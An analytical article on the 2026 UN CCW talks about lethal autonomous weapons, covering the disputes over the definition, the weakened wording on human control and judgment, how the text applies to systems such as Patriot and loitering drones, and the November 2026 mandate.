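**"Operating together".** In November 2024 the group had provisionally agreed on "an integrated combination" of weapons and components, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). By June 2026 this had become "functionally integrated technological components", as quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The American delegate said of "functionally integrated" that it "really doesn't work for us", because what mattered was that the system as a whole performed the functions. Russia wanted to be sure the definition covered systems whose sensors,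 command posts and weapons are in separate places. In den Bosch replaced the phrase with simpler words that he said meant the same.

Sari doubts that they do. A weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so under the old wording the station was not part of the weapon. The phrase "operating together" is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and any of several weapons may strike it. These roles can change from one attack to the next, so nobody can necessarily say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon.

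The word "capable" widens the definition further. Read literally, the definition could cover a sensor or analytical software just because it might feed information to an autonomous weapon. Governments might then have to legally review equipment that is not itself a weapon. Sari doesn't think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but finds it unclear whether anyone intended it. Australia said during the debate that it understood the text was not meant to cover decision-support systems that supply information to an autonomous weapon, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon.

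Under sub-paragraph (a), a weapon falls outside the definition if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or specific group of targets". Designing or programming the weapon, or determining "a set of potential targets", is not enough to exclude it.

Pakistan thought the word "group" made the exception too broad. Armies often identify groups by their characteristics, so if "all tanks of this model" counted as a specific group, the definition would not cover the weapon that worried Pakistan most, one sent against a whole category of objects over a wide area. The ICRC proposed "group of specific targets" to prevent this. In den Bosch refused because each target would then have to be specific and the word "group" would add nothing. Mexico was happy to delete "group" for that reason.

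He dealt with Pakistan's concern in another of his recorded understandings. Under it, a specific group is one that the people responsible for the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation, and not a category within which the system picks its own targets. Nobody disputed this when he invited comments. The Pentagon's directive draws almost the same distinction, so the United States had little reason to object.

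South Africa proposed limiting the definition to systems that can "positively" identify a target, to make identification more reliable. The change would probably have had the opposite effect, because a weapon that was bad at telling tanks from tractors could have fallen outside the definition.

### Control and human judgment

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its draft of 18 December 2025, required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the weapons complied with the law. The adopted report requires "control and human judgment". In the new order, "human" no longer modifies "control".

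The United Kingdom supported the change, arguing that only people can exercise judgement, whereas control can also come from measures that apply to the weapon and the place where an army uses it. Israel objected to the old phrase because it suggested that a person must control the system continuously. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, urged governments to link "human" to both judgement and control. Greece also preferred the old version, but accepted the new one on the understanding that people still exercise the control.

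The British argument has some merit. Software that stops a drone from leaving a four-square-kilometre area controls the drone when nobody is watching, and it may protect civilians better than a tired supervisor. But a government could use the same wording to count a weapon's ordinary programming as control, the weakest of the three interpretations Rebecca Crootof described in 2016.

Ireland suggested that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where an attack may last only seconds. The ICRC took a middle position, saying that the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of each attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon.

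Paragraph 36 deals with how to put this into practice. In the summer draft, according to Human Rights Watch's statement, the measures included:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether an attack is lawful and ethical
- limits on the type of target, area, time, scale and number of attacks
- a guarantee that only a person can change the targets and the mission's parameters
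- a way to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

The ICRC called the measures a bare minimum because they set no maximum area or duration. Canada did not regard them as existing obligations or as a list that states must follow in full.

Turkey joined the consensus only after recording its own interpretation of the text. It said that references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and don't require constant, direct human control in every phase. It also said that paragraph 36(d) allows autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. Under this interpretation, an army could plausibly send a drone to hunt tanks in a large area if an officer had approved the area beforehand.

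Russia's position, that each state should decide what form human control takes, gives states even more discretion. Both governments accepted the phrase, but neither thinks it requires much change.

### What the text lost

The main differences between the drafts and the adopted report are as follows:

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Summer 2026 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of people | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "human judgment and control" | "control and human judgment" |
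| Design and development | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ethical considerations | Yes | Yes | No |
| International law beyond IHL | Yes | Yes | Narrowed |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Not named | Yes | No |
| Duty not to make or transfer weapons that can't be used lawfully | Yes | Yes | No |

Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays a more detailed account from the Washington Post. Three anonymous sources told the Post that the two governments each brought about ten legal experts to a closed meeting, nearly twice as many people as other delegations, and rewrote the text faster than small delegations could respond. Most of the cuts reportedly came in the last 15 hours. One removed a requirement for a person to review targets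 selected by AI before an attack.

The American and Russian governments did not respond to the Post. A few days after the adoption, Austria's delegate complained publicly that "a few delegations" had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute, which gives the account some support. There is therefore good evidence that the text was weakened late, but less evidence about who cut which words.

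Governments gave reasons for many of the changes. On 3 September, In den Bosch removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that "should" would have weakened duties states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Armenia would have liked the text to cover the risk of weapons reaching other users.

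Turkey and Israel argued that the report's paragraph on using autonomous weapons in armed conflict should refer only to IHL. Bangladesh wanted a wider reference, because human rights law, criminal law and the law on when states may use force can also apply. Human Rights Watch describes the result as a narrowing to IHL. But in den Bosch's own summary uses the phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is modelled on the convention's preamble and may be slightly wider. Neither version is well suited to police use of autonomous weapons outside a war.

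Predictability and the three related terms were new in the 2026 drafts, and Mexico welcomed them as a basis for meaningful human control. On 3 September, In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not regard certain terms in that part of the text as agreed under IHL. He tried to keep the terms by explaining what they required, but they had been removed by the time of adoption. The report still requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects, which is weaker than requiring the weapon to behave predictably.

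The limit on targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships, had disappeared earlier. The December draft would only have restricted autonomous weapons to "military objects" within a defined perimeter. On 1 September the ICRC asked for the stricter wording to return. Without it, a weapon could be sent to attack a civilian bus that was carrying soldiers when the commander approved the attack.

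The United States had explained in 2025 why it objected to human control as a legal standard. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, by the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, the American delegation said that the term was new, that international humanitarian law did not require it and that states interpreted it differently. The delegation wanted negotiators to spell out the existing law and specific measures to implement it instead. It said only this would promote "a unified understanding of the legal framework governing LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapons systems).

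This is a good argument against a vague phrase, and critics of "meaningful human control" make much the same one. But it is hard to reconcile with the cuts, because predictability and human review of targets are the kind of specific measures that could have replaced the phrase. The United States could answer that "predictable" is no clearer than "control" unless someone says how predictable a weapon must be. No government is known to have proposed a figure.

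Switzerland warned on 3 September that the revised draft was already the minimum and that further deletions would endanger the whole package. More deletions followed, and Switzerland still joined the consensus. Under the consensus rule, every state can block a text, but a state that wants new rules loses more by doing so than one that is content without them.

The process also left little for outsiders to check. Even the December draft relied on each state to review its own weapons and investigate its own incidents, and only encouraged governments to exchange information about their practices. Turkey added on 4 September that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data.

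### Four systems under the new definition

Applied to weapons and software already in use, the definition gives fairly clear answers in simple cases:

| System | Covered? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot battery in automatic mode | Probably | Governments may later exclude defensive systems |
| Drone locked on to a tank that a pilot marked | No | The software may lose the tank and attack another |
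| Drone searching for any tank | Yes | The answer depends partly on an understanding outside the text |
| Targeting software whose proposals an officer approves | Probably not | The software may become part of a networked weapon |

A Patriot in automatic mode can identify, select and fire at an aircraft without an operator's approval, and the deaths in 2003 show that the result can be lethal. The operator's power to stop a launch does not matter, because the test is whether the battery is *capable* of attacking without intervention. During the talks, Singapore used air defence as an example of an autonomous weapon, but Czechia warned against wording that would automatically cover air and missile defences. Sub-paragraph (c) would let governments exclude them in a later agreement.

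In semi-automatic mode the same battery can still fire by itself, but an operator approves each target, so the exception in sub-paragraph (a) may apply. If it does, whether a Patriot meets the definition changes whenever its crew switches modes. It is also debatable whether the crew that shot down the British Tornado "determined" the target, since the software had classified it as a missile and they had almost no other information.

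A pilot who marks a tank has determined a specific target, so a drone that then follows the tank by itself is outside the definition. France also read the text as not applying if a person does the targeting. The case is harder if the software loses the tank and picks up another, because the pilot determined a target but not the one the drone hit.

The drone may also be able to search for targets on other flights, as Russia's V2U reportedly can. In den Bosch's emphasis on capability suggests that every V2U is an autonomous weapon, but the exception suggests that it isn't one on a flight when a pilot has chosen the target. An inspector who examined a V2U on the ground could establish, at most, that it was able to search for targets.

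A drone that searches for any tank is the clearest case, because its user has chosen only a category and the drone chooses the individual tank. A government might still argue that all the enemy's tanks in a valley are one "specific group of targets". The recorded understanding is a strong argument against that reading, but it is a chairman's statement about a non-binding report.

The line is less clear when time passes between the order and the strike. Suppose an officer identifies a formation of ten tanks at noon and sends a drone that arrives three hours later. If the formation has left and other tanks have taken its place, the officer did not determine the targets, although the order would make it look as if they had. Brazil raised this problem in relation to drones that can circle for hours or even days before they strike. It wanted the exception to apply only if people also determine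 the time and circumstances of the attack. Ireland agreed that an operator's assessment gets less reliable the longer a weapon searches. In den Bosch added "and the moment of engagement" to the draft on 31 August, but the understandings he recorded on 4 September mention only the choice of target.

Whether the SMArt 155 artillery shell is an autonomous weapon under the text can depend on what the crew knows, even though the shell and its software stay the same. If the crew fire it at a column they have located, they have probably determined a specific group, but if they fire it at a wood where they expect to find armoured vehicles, it is an autonomous weapon.

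Targeting software such as Lavender or Maven probably falls outside the text. On the ordinary reading, the officer who approves a proposal determines the specific target, so no part of the process is an autonomous weapon. Under Sari's argument about networks, this could change if an army connected the software to a drone that could act on proposals without approval. The software and the drone would then be "operating together", and both would be parts of one weapon.

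The bigger difficulty is the word "determine", because the definition doesn't specify how much a person must know. The Israeli officer who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name made the formal decision, as does Article 36's operator with the fire button. If making the formal decision is enough to determine a target, even a very weak human role takes the system outside the text, so the rules on control and judgement never apply to it.

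### The mandate of November 2026

The report recommended that the review conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue. Before the conference, supporters of a treaty tried to show how many they were. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. By early September, according to Human Rights Watch, the count was 76 states, including 70 of the 128 CCW parties, a narrow majority.

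Austria argued at the preparatory meeting that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve anything the group had failed to resolve in its last week. Austria wanted negotiations on a protocol, while Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. The United Kingdom and China both asked for a new mandate by consensus without committing themselves to a treaty.

The conference was due to end on Friday 20 November but ran into Saturday. According to the legal news site Jurist, it gave the group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. The group is to recommend either a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, and the parties will choose between them only at the end. Because the group and the parties still work by consensus, any government that opposes a treaty can block it again in 2028.

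The September talks suggest that governments resist stronger rules even when they don't know whether the rules will bind them, so putting off that question may not help. Turkey objected to the word "must" in a document that everyone agreed was not a treaty, because it feared that others would later cite the document as evidence of existing law. Governments that expect the next text to become binding have even more reason to contest each word.

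The main positions hardly moved in November. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law was enough. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* explains that Russia relies on each country's own legal reviews to filter out unlawful weapons, and expects autonomy to reduce civilian harm by helping armies tell military targets from civilian ones. Turkey opposes a binding instrument. India is mainly concerned that rules about "technological components" could hold back civilian research, because most of these components have more peaceful uses than military ones. It says many developing countries share this concern.

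Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it, which is a looser test than being ready to negotiate on the September text. Ukraine, which uses these weapons and suffers attacks from them, was more cautious in the talks. Its delegate wanted wording to protect the victims of war, but said an agreement would work only if states were ready to accept it.

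Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The mandate goes further than the last one, which asked only for elements. The ICRC regretted that the parties had not agreed to start negotiating binding rules immediately. Stop Killer Robots complained that the delay would postpone a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The Holy See and Sri Lanka had asked for such a ban on 31 August.

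### The General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty could take the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no single government has a veto. The Assembly has adopted three resolutions on autonomous weapons, beginning with 78/241 in December 2023. The latest, 80/57, reaffirms the existing rule that nobody may use a weapon that can't comply with international humanitarian law. Such resolutions don't bind governments, but the Assembly could also vote to open treaty negotiations.

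If the motion needed a two-thirds majority and all 98 states on the campaign's November list voted in favour, it would pass unless at least 50 states voted against it, since abstentions don't count. Some of the 98 might drop out, because a state that is open to a treaty inside the CCW may not support one that the large military powers have refused to join.

Those powers want to keep the subject in Geneva. Russia told the UN in 2024 that the CCW was the forum "best suited" to it, and in September 2026 called discussions anywhere else counterproductive. The United States also pointed to the Geneva group in its submission to the UN. Even the United Kingdom, which warmly welcomed the September report, describes the CCW as uniquely suited to the work.

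A group of willing states could also negotiate outside the UN, as the governments that banned cluster munitions did. They could restore what the Geneva talks removed, including the limit to military objectives by nature, and ban weapons that target people. Most of the states with the largest arsenals would probably stay out at first. For now, supporters of a treaty are pursuing both routes, and Resolution 80/57 welcomes the work of the Geneva group.
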